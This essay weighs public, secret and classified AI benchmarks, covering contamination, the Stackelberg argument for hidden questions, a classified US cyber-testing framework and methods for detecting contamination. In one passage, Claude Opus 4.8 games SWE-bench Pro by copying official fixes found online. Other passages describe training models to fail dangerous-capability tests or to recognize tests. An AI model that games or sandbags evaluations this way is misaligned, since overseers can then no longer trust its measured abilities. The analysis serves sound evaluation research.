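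Epoch AI's FrontierMath, most of whose problems are secret, is another example. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems after the benchmark had been in use for 18 months. The following month, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Most people who had relied on FrontierMath scores could not have found these errors themselves because they could not see the problems.

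But this example also supports keeping tests secret. Epoch AI found, announced and fixed the errors within two years of launch, without publishing the problems. MMLU has been public since 2020, and people are still finding wrong answers in it. Some of its errors carried over into MMLU-Pro, its intended replacement. These cases do not show that public tests get repaired sooner. The clearer advantage of publishing is that users can discard a bad question as soon as anyone reports it, without waiting for the owner to act.

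Some faults also stay hidden from everyone until models improve. CORE-Bench Hard asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied records of what agents did on the benchmark's 45 tasks and found 15 with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts. Earlier agents had rarely got far enough to run into either. The owner of a private test could study such records too, so this kind of checking depends more on good records and strong agents than on publication.

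### The reply to contamination

The obvious objection to open tests is that developers can train models on them. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper, tested an extreme case by training "cheating" models on the test questions from all ten parts of HELM-lite, a smaller version of HELM. Nothing in an open benchmark prevents a developer from doing the same.

Supporters reply that outsiders can see when a public test is spoiled, and can then replace it. One way to check is to compare dates, since each flaw in CyberGym has a public disclosure date and developers usually state when a model's training data ends. A model that had memorized answers should do better on flaws disclosed before its training data ended than on later ones. Zhang and colleagues cite a case from another hacking benchmark, in which a Claude 3 model beat the median human score on problems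 from a 2022 competition final but scored no points on the 2023 final, which came after its training data ended.

Wang and colleagues ran the same check on four models and found no significant difference, but they had too few newer flaws for this to be very reassuring. GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the 142 newer ones. With a sample that small, the gap would have to reach about five points to be statistically significant, so memorization could account for nearly half of the model's score on the older flaws without the check detecting it.

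Replacement, the second half of the reply, has worked reasonably well for hacking tests. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), an open successor to CyberGym, has 920 tasks in which agents must find a flaw, trigger it and write the fix. A largely automated process turns newly recorded flaws into tasks, so the benchmark can keep growing. Fields without a steady public supply of new problems would have to pay experts to write them.

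Researchers can correct the scientific record by showing that a public test was spoiled, but the correction may come months too late for a developer who used the inflated or meaningless score to decide whether to release a model. Still, a developer who relies on a faulty private test has the same problem, and may never learn that the test was faulty.

### Where openness is hardest to defend

The case for full publication is weakest when the test itself teaches something harmful. Even CyberGym withholds the inputs that trigger newly discovered flaws until the flaws are fixed or 90 days have passed, and its tests use only flaws that maintainers had fixed at least three months earlier. These limits reduce the danger but don't remove it, because many users are slow to install fixes.

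If an answer key explains how to overcome a difficult step in making a pathogen, it will still work years later, because biology can't be fixed with an update as software can, and nobody can recall the copies. Zhang and colleagues' argument that similar material is already public does not apply to an answer that experts wrote specially for the test. HELM's medical version sets a precedent for an exception by withholding some questions to protect patients' confidentiality. A similar exception for hazardous answers would leave most benchmarks fully open, but it would cover many of the tests that governments most want outsiders to be able to check.

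## The case for secret questions and a public design

Truong and colleagues, most of whom work at Stanford, want benchmarks to have private content and a public design. To illustrate how much familiar questions can help, they cite a small trial of GPT-4 on easy problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. The model solved all ten older problems and none of the ten recent ones.

### Four tests that already hide something

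The closest precedent is the SAT. The College Board publishes studies of how well scores predict college grades for different demographic groups, so a university can check whether the scores are useful without seeing any live questions. A similar study of a hacking test would compare models' scores with what the models could do against real networks.

Secrecy has not stopped people from preparing for the SAT, though. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) opens with the SAT as an example of gaming, because students can raise their scores through intensive preparation or repeated attempts without becoming more likely to succeed at university. Tutors don't need the live questions when they know what kinds of questions to expect. The SAT is good evidence that a test can have secret questions and a public design, but not that this prevents people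 from targeting the test.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has tested face-recognition programs in a similar way for about two decades. Companies submit their programs, and NIST runs them all on the same hidden images, which it often keeps secret even after the test. It publishes how often each program wrongly matches two different people or fails to match two pictures of the same person. In 2019 it also reported how race, age and sex affected the results. Truong and colleagues call this the gold standard for face recognition, although they rate its design only moderately public because outsiders learn little about the specific tasks.

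The company Scale AI runs a set of private leaderboards called SEAL. Experts in each field write the questions. Scale AI describes its general methods but not the details, so SEAL is much less open about its design than the SAT. Scale AI may exclude a model whose developer could have seen the questions during an earlier test. Outsiders can't rerun the tests or study individual mistakes. Scale AI has a conflict of interest because it sells training data to developers whose models it ranks.

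On Chatbot Arena, members of the public ask whatever they like, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Models cannot memorize questions that users have not yet thought of. But Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on the site and published only the strongest. If all 27 had been equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would have been about 20 points too high on average.

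Truong and colleagues conclude from this case that testers should also hide the formula that turns votes into ratings, and control which results developers can report. Only the second measure would have helped against Meta's tactic, because a company can pick the best of 27 ratings without knowing how the site calculated them.

### Why hidden questions change the developer's plan

In the theoretical argument, testing is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The tester moves first by choosing a test and what to reveal about it. The developer then decides how to train its model, and the tester scores the model. The tester wants broad ability, while the developer wants a high score.

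Suppose a field contains 10,000 possible questions and the test uses 100 of them. With a fixed budget, a developer can either drill its model on any 100 questions until the model gets them all right, or train it more broadly so that it can answer 30% of the whole field. If the questions are public, drilling scores 100 and broad training scores about 30. If the tester draws the 100 questions at random and keeps them secret, an average of only one drilled question appears on the test, so drilling scores about 1, while broad training still scores about 30.

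The argument also applies to a dangerous-capability test on which the developer wants a low score. If the questions were public, the developer could train the model to fail only those. To get a low score on secret questions, it would have to either weaken the model's ability across the field, which would make the model safer, or teach the model to recognize tests in general.

*Design*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, proves a general version of this result. A developer that can see the test gains nothing from improving on tasks outside it. The tester doesn't have to choose the questions at random, as long as they stay secret. But developers can still overfit to a hidden test through repeated submissions, because even the scores reveal a little about it. The Ladder algorithm limits this by publishing a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin and otherwise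 repeating the old one, so the developer learns almost nothing from most submissions.

Truong and colleagues also rely on Braverman and Garg, who studied a slightly different question. In one of their examples, half of the applicants are qualified. An applicant gains 1 from being accepted, and an unqualified applicant loses 0.5 by faking the qualification. If the examiner accepts everyone who looks qualified, all the unqualified applicants fake it, and the examiner is right about only half of the applicants.

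Now suppose the examiner announces that it will also accept a random half of those who look unqualified. Faking raises an applicant's chance from 50% to 100%, a gain of 0.5, which does not outweigh the effort. Nobody fakes, so the examiner correctly judges all the qualified applicants and half of the unqualified ones, an accuracy of 75%.

The only secret here is how the coin will land. The examiner publishes the rule, and Braverman and Garg dismiss secret rules as impractical because information leaks over time. Their method fails if the examiner can't commit to it. Once all applicants are honest, the examiner could reach 100% accuracy by rejecting everyone who looks unqualified, and applicants who expect this will start faking again. The example supports making tests unpredictable, but only indirectly supports hiding their questions.

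### A two-skill example

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) offer a closer match in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*. They model a worker with two tasks who knows which one is easier, while the employer does not. They trace the idea back to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every part of a subject if they couldn't predict which part the examiners would choose.

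Their model can describe a developer whose AI needs two skills, finding software flaws (A) and exploiting them (B). Only the developer knows that B costs 20% more to improve. Reaching level a in the first skill and level b in the second costs ½(a + 1.2b)². Suppose the tester announces that each unit of either skill will earn the developer 11 in customers and investment. Because B costs more for the same reward, the developer improves only A, choosing a = 11 and b = 0.

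Now suppose the tester will count only one skill, at 22 per unit, and will toss a coin to decide which. Each skill still earns 11 per unit on average, but a developer that ignores B has an even chance of earning nothing. If the developer dislikes risk, the equations of Ederer and colleagues give its best plan:

a + 1.2b = 22 / (1 + 1.2) = 10

a − b = ln(1.2) / (0.01 × 22) ≈ 0.83

The first equation sets costs equal to rewards. At the best plan, another unit of A costs a + 1.2b and another unit of B costs 1.2 times as much. Only one of these two extra units will earn 22, so their costs must add up to 22. In the second equation, 0.01 is the developer's aversion to risk. A developer this cautious would accept a certain 59 in place of a coin toss between 220 and nothing. The solution is about 5.0 units of A and 4.2 of B.

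The table compares this plan with one that spends the same amount, 50, entirely on A. The last two columns subtract that cost.

| Plan | Reward if A counts | Reward if B counts | Average gain | Value to the cautious developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units of A, none of B | 220 | 0 | 60 | 9 |
| 5.0 units of A, 4.2 of B | 110 | 92 | 51 | 50 |

The cautious developer strongly prefers the balanced plan. A developer that cared only about the average would still put everything into A.

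### When the argument fails

The two-skill result therefore depends on the developer's attitude to risk. A developer less than about a twelfth as cautious as the one in this example would ignore B completely. AI companies may well be that bold, because if only first place on a leaderboard attracts attention, a risky plan that might win can be better than a safe one that would come third.

Ederer and colleagues identify other cases in which an open rule is better. A tester that knows skill B takes more effort can announce a higher reward for it. A tester that cares little about balance has no reason to impose the extra risk, which the employer in their model has to pay the worker to bear. But their result does not require the tester to commit to the odds in advance, so it avoids the main weakness of Braverman and Garg's method.

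In the drilling example, even a developer that is indifferent to risk and cares only about its average score does better with broad training when the questions are secret. The case for hiding individual questions is therefore stronger than the case for hiding which skills count, which fits with keeping the content private and the design public.

Secrecy can also backfire. Truong and colleagues cite Ghalme and colleagues, who showed that a hidden rule can classify people less accurately than an open one, particularly when its designer doesn't know what people believe about it. They also cite Bechavod and colleagues, who found that people can pool what they learn from their results, which helps some groups more than others. A large developer that submits many models could gain a similar advantage over a small one. Where preparing for a test teaches the skill being tested, hiding the test may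 discourage useful work.

The most serious gap is targeting, because secret questions can still be predictable. The Stanford AIMS Lab points out that each released set of questions makes the next one easier to predict. Its chapter recommends publishing what ability the test measures and a separate set of practice questions, but hiding both the real questions and the process that produces them. This would make targeting harder, but it would also hide part of what Truong and colleagues want outsiders to examine.

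### What government evaluators recommend

The Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government bodies that test AI, gives similar advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?* It recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default, and at least state the purpose of a test, its method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results, and any conflicts of interest.

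The network would withhold data that is dangerous in itself, such as detailed questions and answers about making weapons. It would also withhold what testers learn from attacking a model, since others could use an account of how they got past its safeguards to do the same. Finally, it would withhold test questions at risk of contamination, even if they are harmless.

How much detail to share depends on the audience. The public should get enough to understand a result without getting help to misuse the model. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls, and developers may need a full account of the weaknesses in their own models. For a dangerous data set, the network suggests publishing how its makers built and checked it, perhaps with invented examples. This is a practical way to avoid publishing hazardous answers, although outsiders still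 couldn't check whether a particular answer was right.

On scoring, the AAIMES Network disagrees with Truong and colleagues. It wants evaluators to make clear the scoring formula or code and the instructions they give to human or AI graders. The network has the better case, because faults in a scoring program are much easier to find when people can read it. Ansari and colleagues, for example, found programs that rejected correct physics answers. Publishing a program may help developers exploit its quirks, but testers can correct those once someone reports them.

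The AAIMES Network also recommends keeping a large proportion of the questions secret, because a developer can train on imitations of even a small published sample. Evaluators have not yet agreed on how much to withhold. The secret questions can also serve as a control, since a contaminated model should do worse on them than on the published questions.

This control is fairly weak on a small test. Suppose a tester publishes 100 of 500 equally difficult questions and a model gets about 80% right. The standard error of the difference between its scores on the published and secret questions is about 4.5 points, so the model would have to score about 9 points higher on the published questions for the gap to be statistically significant. Publishing 250 questions would reduce the required gap to 7 points, but it would give developers more questions to imitate.

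### NIST's platform for unreleased data

NIST (2026) is applying this approach to AI models more generally. In July it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary program that tests models on data their developers have never seen. Outside organizations supply a data set and a task, and developers submit models. NIST hosts the tests as a neutral party and publishes each model's scores with a measure of uncertainty.

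The program began with three tests, all of which require models to interpret images. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials for the test on controlling quantum dots (tiny structures that hold individual electrons), 10,000 for the one on checking variations in human DNA, and 3,000 for the one on recognizing public-safety emergencies. NIST publishes a test plan and names the scoring measure for each test, but it promises in its *FAQs* to protect the data and the submitted models as "controlled unclassified information", a US category for sensitive material that is not classified.

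The platform is a good working example of private content with a public design, but it is still small, and none of its first three tests measures a dangerous capability. It opened with results from one example model, and NIST plans to add tests in four phases until there are hundreds. NIST warns against assuming that a model's results on the first few tasks will carry over to new ones.

### The developer's servers

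The main objection to private tests is that a tester usually has to show the questions to the developer. Most leading models run on machines that their developers control, so the tester sends the full text of each question to those machines, where the developer can store it. After one complete run, the developer could have a copy of every question.

A student takes the SAT in a supervised room and leaves with only a partial memory of it, which doesn't automatically pass to the next student. A developer's copy of an AI test is exact and permanent, and the company can use it to train every later model. Truong and colleagues accept this difference and conclude that AI tests need stricter secrecy than the SAT.

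The stored questions come without the answer key, but this may offer little protection, because the developer can pay experts or use a stronger model to answer them. In a hacking exercise, the record of a successful attempt already contains a solution.

A private test still has some advantages over a public one. The first run can be fair, because the developer receives the questions only after it has trained the model. Rival developers don't receive them. And questions that stay off the web can't enter training data through ordinary web collection, so the developer could train on them only by using its stored copy, deliberately or carelessly.

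Later runs are less trustworthy, so Truong and colleagues recommend changing the questions, generating new ones or limiting how often each model is tested on them. Replacing questions quickly gets expensive. A tester that ran a 500-question test every month and never reused a question would need 6,000 new questions a year, and experts might have to write all of them. Whether such measures make tests last longer in practice is a separate question.

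The other solution is to run the model somewhere the developer can't watch. Testers can already do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download, and NIST did it with face-recognition programs. For closed models, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement between its Center for AI Standards and Innovation and OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for secure computing between organizations. The two are studying ways to test a model while keeping the model, the data or the benchmark confidential. These methods would be most useful for unreleased models, which developers have strong reasons not to hand over.

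## The case for classified tests and results

A government that classifies a test can hide the questions, design and scores, as well as the rules for deciding which models need special treatment. The United States chose this approach for tests of hacking ability in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

The order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified testing process and a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, while CISA helps defend civilian ones.

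The classified process covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so tests for biological weapons fall outside it. The agencies must use it to assess models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Read literally, this phrase refers to the choice of threshold, but Tech Policy Press takes it to also include the final decision on each model.

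The voluntary framework lets developers ask whether a model under development counts as covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early. One aim of early access is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer releases the model to its trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as ending at public release. A developer planning to release a model to its partners on October 1 and to the public on November 1 could give the government access from September 1, two months before the public release.

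The order expressly rules out any reading that would authorize a mandatory license or permit for new models. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute authorizing it. But developers cannot opt out of the label. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that the NSA's assessments are not voluntary and that developers may never learn the results. In practice, the agency would need a developer's help to test an unreleased model, but it can test any model on sale or free to download.

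Developers soon had another reason to doubt that cooperation was optional. On June 12, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 being suspended worldwide. This account comes from the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), which the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in its lawsuit to obtain the framework's text. The bureau used its export-control powers rather than the order, and lifted the restrictions on June 30.

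### Why a government might want secrecy

The order gives no reason for classifying the tests. Its opening section lists a general aim of protecting American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries". Semafor asked the White House why it was keeping the framework private and got no answer. Officials gave their fullest reasons in an October letter to Protect Democracy, citing national security, confidential business information and internal legal advice. Those reasons concern the framework and related records, not the tests. The arguments below about theft, thresholds and secret hacking methods are therefore a reconstruction of the best case for secrecy, not a summary of what officials have said.

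A hostile state could use published results to decide which model to steal. Suppose five companies each have an unreleased model, only one of which can break into well-defended networks, and a spy agency has the resources to steal one. The agency would have a one-in-five chance of getting the dangerous model if it picked at random, but would know which one to steal if it could read the test results. Criminals could also use results to choose among models already on sale.

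But developers already reveal much of this information, as OpenAI did with Astra and Anthropic does in its system cards. Secrecy is most useful when a government finds something the developer has not published, such as a model's unusual ability to attack power station control systems.

A known threshold could encourage developers to stop just below it. If a model were covered once it solved 60 of 100 hacking exercises, a developer whose model solved 63 could train it to fail five of them. The model would be almost as dangerous but would not be covered. If the developer knew only that the threshold was between 40 and 80, it would have to keep the model below 40 to be sure of avoiding coverage, which would mean giving up much more ability. Even critics of the framework's secrecy accept that fixed limits have this weakness. In another article, Tech Policy Press notes that developers can stay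 under a limit based on computing power by arranging how they use it.

Developers would eventually work out a hidden threshold, because they learn something about it each time the government tells them whether a model is covered. If a developer could submit models with well-chosen scores, three answers would narrow the threshold's possible range from 40 points to 5. The threshold also matters less while the framework is voluntary, since a developer that wants to avoid an early review can decline to take part.

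The best argument for classifying a test, instead of just keeping it private, is that realistic tests may draw on secret knowledge. The NSA knows about software flaws and foreign hacking methods that no public benchmark includes. A cyber range built around another country's techniques would show whether a model could carry out that country's attacks. Publishing the range, or even describing it in detail, would show that country what the NSA had discovered.

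For this to work, the NSA has to run its tests without showing them to the developer, which normally sees every question sent to its servers. The framework may allow that. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that models under review would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them and limits on employees' access. The government could keep the questions to itself if it controls those environments, but some of the developer's staff might still see classified material if the developer does.

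Protecting secret methods is a good reason to hide a test's content and much of its design, but a weaker reason to hide its results, because a government could announce that a model had crossed the threshold without revealing how it found out.

### From the June instruction to the withheld framework

Before the order, the government's main tester of AI models was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and said its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI had to take the announcement down shortly afterward, while the White House was working on its order. The order doesn't mention CAISI, but it requires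 the agencies to consult NIST's director.

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources. Those sources linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and expected CAISI to keep testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that no law sets out CAISI's responsibilities, which probably made it easier for officials to change its work.

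CAISI still published some of its work. In July, it and the UK AI Security Institute released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. They found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations.

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official saying the White House would not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, White House staff went through the final version with selected companies.

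Sources briefed on those meetings told Axios that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Because it excludes open models, it does not cover China's strongest ones. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer, an AI policy specialist at the consultancy Monument Advocacy, who said that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. Later that month, a senior NSA official said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

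Protect Democracy requested the framework from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7, and sued them on September 1. Two weeks later, it had received 132 pages of records from the White House science office. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost every useful passage was blacked out. The pages did show that the office's director and the US chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

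The two sides then reached an agreement in September, but the administration still refused to produce the main documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director said that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the accompanying index:

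| Record | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberations |
| Draft executive order, May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

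Even this short index shows that the messages about trusted partners began five weeks before the date on the framework, so the government was helping decide who got early access before it had finished writing the rules.

The national security claim is also hard to reconcile with what the official said in August. The government told Protect Democracy that releasing the information "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". But the exemption it used protects only properly classified information, and the official had implied that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified the document later, or the seven pages may include material from the classified testing process. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds as of early November.

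CAISI has become less independent. The Associated Press reported on November 8 that the center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Two former officials said the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the story worry that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring it more influence and money. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

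### Objections to hiding the tests

Classification makes it harder to find a test's mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the NSA's director can both set the standard and judge models against it, with no outside expert to catch errors. Even FrontierMath, which specialists wrote, turned out to have fatal errors in about a third of its problems. Similar errors in a classified hacking test could cause the NSA to miss a dangerous model or label a harmless one dangerous.

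The Federation would keep the tests secret but let more people check them. It wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and experience with classified work, and limits on their outside contracts keep them from depending on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

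Defenders of the current process could reply that another layer of review would take time and give more people access to secrets. The Federation accepts that its plan would require time and money but thinks both are manageable. The plan need not shorten the 30-day review of a model, because assessors could examine the tests before any model arrived. A more serious problem is that the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors these centers. The centers could probably find broken exercises and bad scoring programs, but they would be less able to resist political pressure from the government.

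### Objections to hiding the results

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, supports the NSA's role in testing but wants CAISI to keep publishing its findings. In a letter to two White House officials on June 26, Budd (2026) asked them to allow this "to the extent possible", arguing that published findings help other researchers. He also pointed to CAISI's earlier reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

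The same reports help attackers choose a model, but that is a weak reason to hide results on open-weight models. Attackers can download and test these models themselves, while a small business that uses one may lack the skill to do so. Criminals could learn from the Kimi K3 assessment that the model's safeguards would not stop them, but everyone else could learn of the danger too. The reason is stronger for an unreleased American model, which outsiders cannot test. Budd's wording would allow those results to stay secret.

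Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, made a narrower complaint in a letter on August 13 (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He objected that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models had left out findings on propaganda and censorship. The administration's own AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study both and to publish its evaluations "as appropriate".

Those last two words give the administration some discretion, but the security arguments for using it are weak here. A thief or hacker gains nothing from learning that a model repeats Communist Party positions. Chinese developers might train their models to pass a published censorship test, but CAISI could prevent that by publishing the results but keeping the questions secret.

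Publishing after a delay might work better than permanent secrecy for results that really are sensitive. Khanna's letter cites estimates that Chinese models are only three to six months behind the leading American ones. If so, a year-old result would be of little help to a Chinese spy choosing which American model to steal. It would come too late to influence the tested model's release, but researchers could still check whether the tests had predicted how people later used it. The government would have to leave out anything that revealed its methods or an unfixed flaw.

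Hiding results from the developer is much harder to justify. If the developer did not know that the NSA had found its model could attack hospital networks, it would have no reason to add a safeguard. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but does not guarantee that they will.

### Objections to hiding the rules

The order classifies the benchmarking process but does not say the framework should be classified. Protect Democracy relies heavily on this distinction in its lawsuit and says secrecy is already affecting people outside the process. California legislators, for example, had to consider their own AI standards without seeing the federal ones, and investors had to commit money under rules they could not read.

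Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes in the government's favor that the order does not require it to publish the framework. Some of the withheld records may also deserve protection. Companies might stop sharing their customer lists if the government published them, and a list of trusted partners would show thieves where else to look for a powerful unreleased model. But these reasons do not apply to general criteria for who can become a partner. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that NIST publish such criteria, which would let outsiders judge whether the selection was fair.

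In *The Many Open Questions*, published on the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect the UK AI Security Institute, which also tests models. Conner calls the system "de facto" licensing. The Center for American Progress does too in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which says the framework is voluntary "in name only".

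The administration can answer that its order rules out mandatory licensing. That is a good legal answer, but it does not show how much pressure developers face in practice. A framework could make refusal very costly without using the word "license", for example by tying government contracts to participation. Publishing the framework's seven pages, with any sensitive passages removed, would help settle the matter, but the government says it cannot release any part of them.

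Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that regulating in secret is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", as well as for avoidable mistakes. Congressional committees can examine secret programs behind closed doors, which would partly answer this concern. But Allen (2026), writing for Protect Democracy in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, says the administration is making these decisions without any congressional oversight.

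Secrecy may also make the framework less effective. Semafor reports industry concern that companies left out of the briefings may not volunteer for a review they know so little about. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that even the companies that attended are largely relying on memory. Test questions can be kept from developers until the test, but developers need to read the framework's rules to follow them reliably.

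The exact threshold is the rule with the strongest case for secrecy, because developers who knew it could aim just below it. The government could keep the threshold classified and still publish how long a review can last, what security it requires and how a developer can challenge a decision. It could also privately tell each developer, early in a model's development, whether the model is likely to be covered.

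## How much of a high score comes from training on the test

The clearest sign of contamination is a model that reproduces the test from memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment on four Chinese base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved questions and one unsolved one, and let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with the next questions in the test, in their published order and with the official answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval's programming problems this way, including a misspelling of "example" in one. DeepSeek's base model reproduced 9%.

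A model that can recite a question might also be able to solve it, so we can't work out how much leaked questions raised its score just by counting them.

### How test questions reach a model

ERNIE's training data almost certainly contained copies of the test files. People copy these files into code repositories, tutorials and the appendices of papers, so a developer has to filter out far more than the original download pages.

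Coding benchmarks can also leak because the answers are often older than the benchmark. SWE-bench's problems come from bugs that programmers had already fixed in open-source software. A model that trains on the software's later code or release notes has trained on the solution, even if the model's developer removed every copy of the benchmark. In some problems, the bug's description or comments also give the answer. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which such problems accounted for 32.67% of the successful fixes.

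A paraphrase or translation of a test question carries the same information in different words. One GSM8K problem asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. If a web page instead describes Ana, who writes three pages to each of her two sisters every Tuesday and Friday, the answer is still 624.

Developers can also produce such variants deliberately, as synthetic training data. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn each GSM8K test problem into a short program that generates new versions with correct answers. This cost about $100 for all 1,319 problems. They made the variants to test models, but point out that the same programs can generate training data. A developer that trained on such variants could truthfully say that its data contained none of the original questions. Very close variants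 count as contamination and looser imitations as targeting, but there is no sharp line between the two.

A model can also find the answers during the test. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer coding tasks. In 57% of them, the model found the official fix on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's stored history. When Jain blocked both sources, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a coding tool and promotes its own private benchmark, but Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

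Opus 4.8 copied the fix in 63% of its successful attempts, which accounts for about 55 of its 87 points. Blocking the copying lowered its score by only 14 points, so it could apparently have solved about three-quarters of the tasks where it had copied without doing so.

### Detecting contamination

The most direct method is to search the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. A developer might remove every document that shares 13 words in a row with a test question. This catches exact copies but misses the page about Ana. It also raises false alarms. For example, SQuAD, a reading test, uses passages from Wikipedia, which developers have good reasons to include in their training data. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) describes a tool that can find rephrased questions, but the tool also needs the training data, which few developers publish.

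Outsiders can search a model's output instead, as the recitation experiment did, but this method can raise false alarms too. All four base models seemed to recite 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, but its questions come in nearly identical pairs, so a model can produce one from the other. The method can also miss training on the test, because a model may have learned the answers even if it recites nothing.

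Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found a way to test for contamination without seeing the training data or getting the model to recite the benchmark. The order of questions in most benchmarks is arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the benchmark file should assign about the same probability to the questions in any order. If it trained on the file, it should assign a higher probability to the published order.

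The researchers divide the file into 50 blocks of neighboring questions. They shuffle each block about 50 times and calculate

sᵢ = log p(block i in published order) − average log p(block i in shuffled orders)

If the model has not seen the file, these differences should average about zero. A standard statistical test then gives the probability of getting an average as high as the observed one by chance alone.

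To check the method, Oren and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, each repeated between one and 100 times. When a test set appeared ten or more times, the probability of getting a result that strong by chance was less than one in a billion. The method missed all three test sets that appeared only once. In a further experiment, it began to detect test sets reliably at about four copies.

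The method fails if the copies in the training data are paraphrased or in a different order, and it works only on models whose probabilities are available. It can also wrongly flag a model when the published order is not arbitrary. On 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files, it flagged at least one of two models that could not have trained on them. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the method on tests in several languages and flagged several open models, but some of these results may be false alarms. One of the tests, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage, and a model may predict them better when they stay together.

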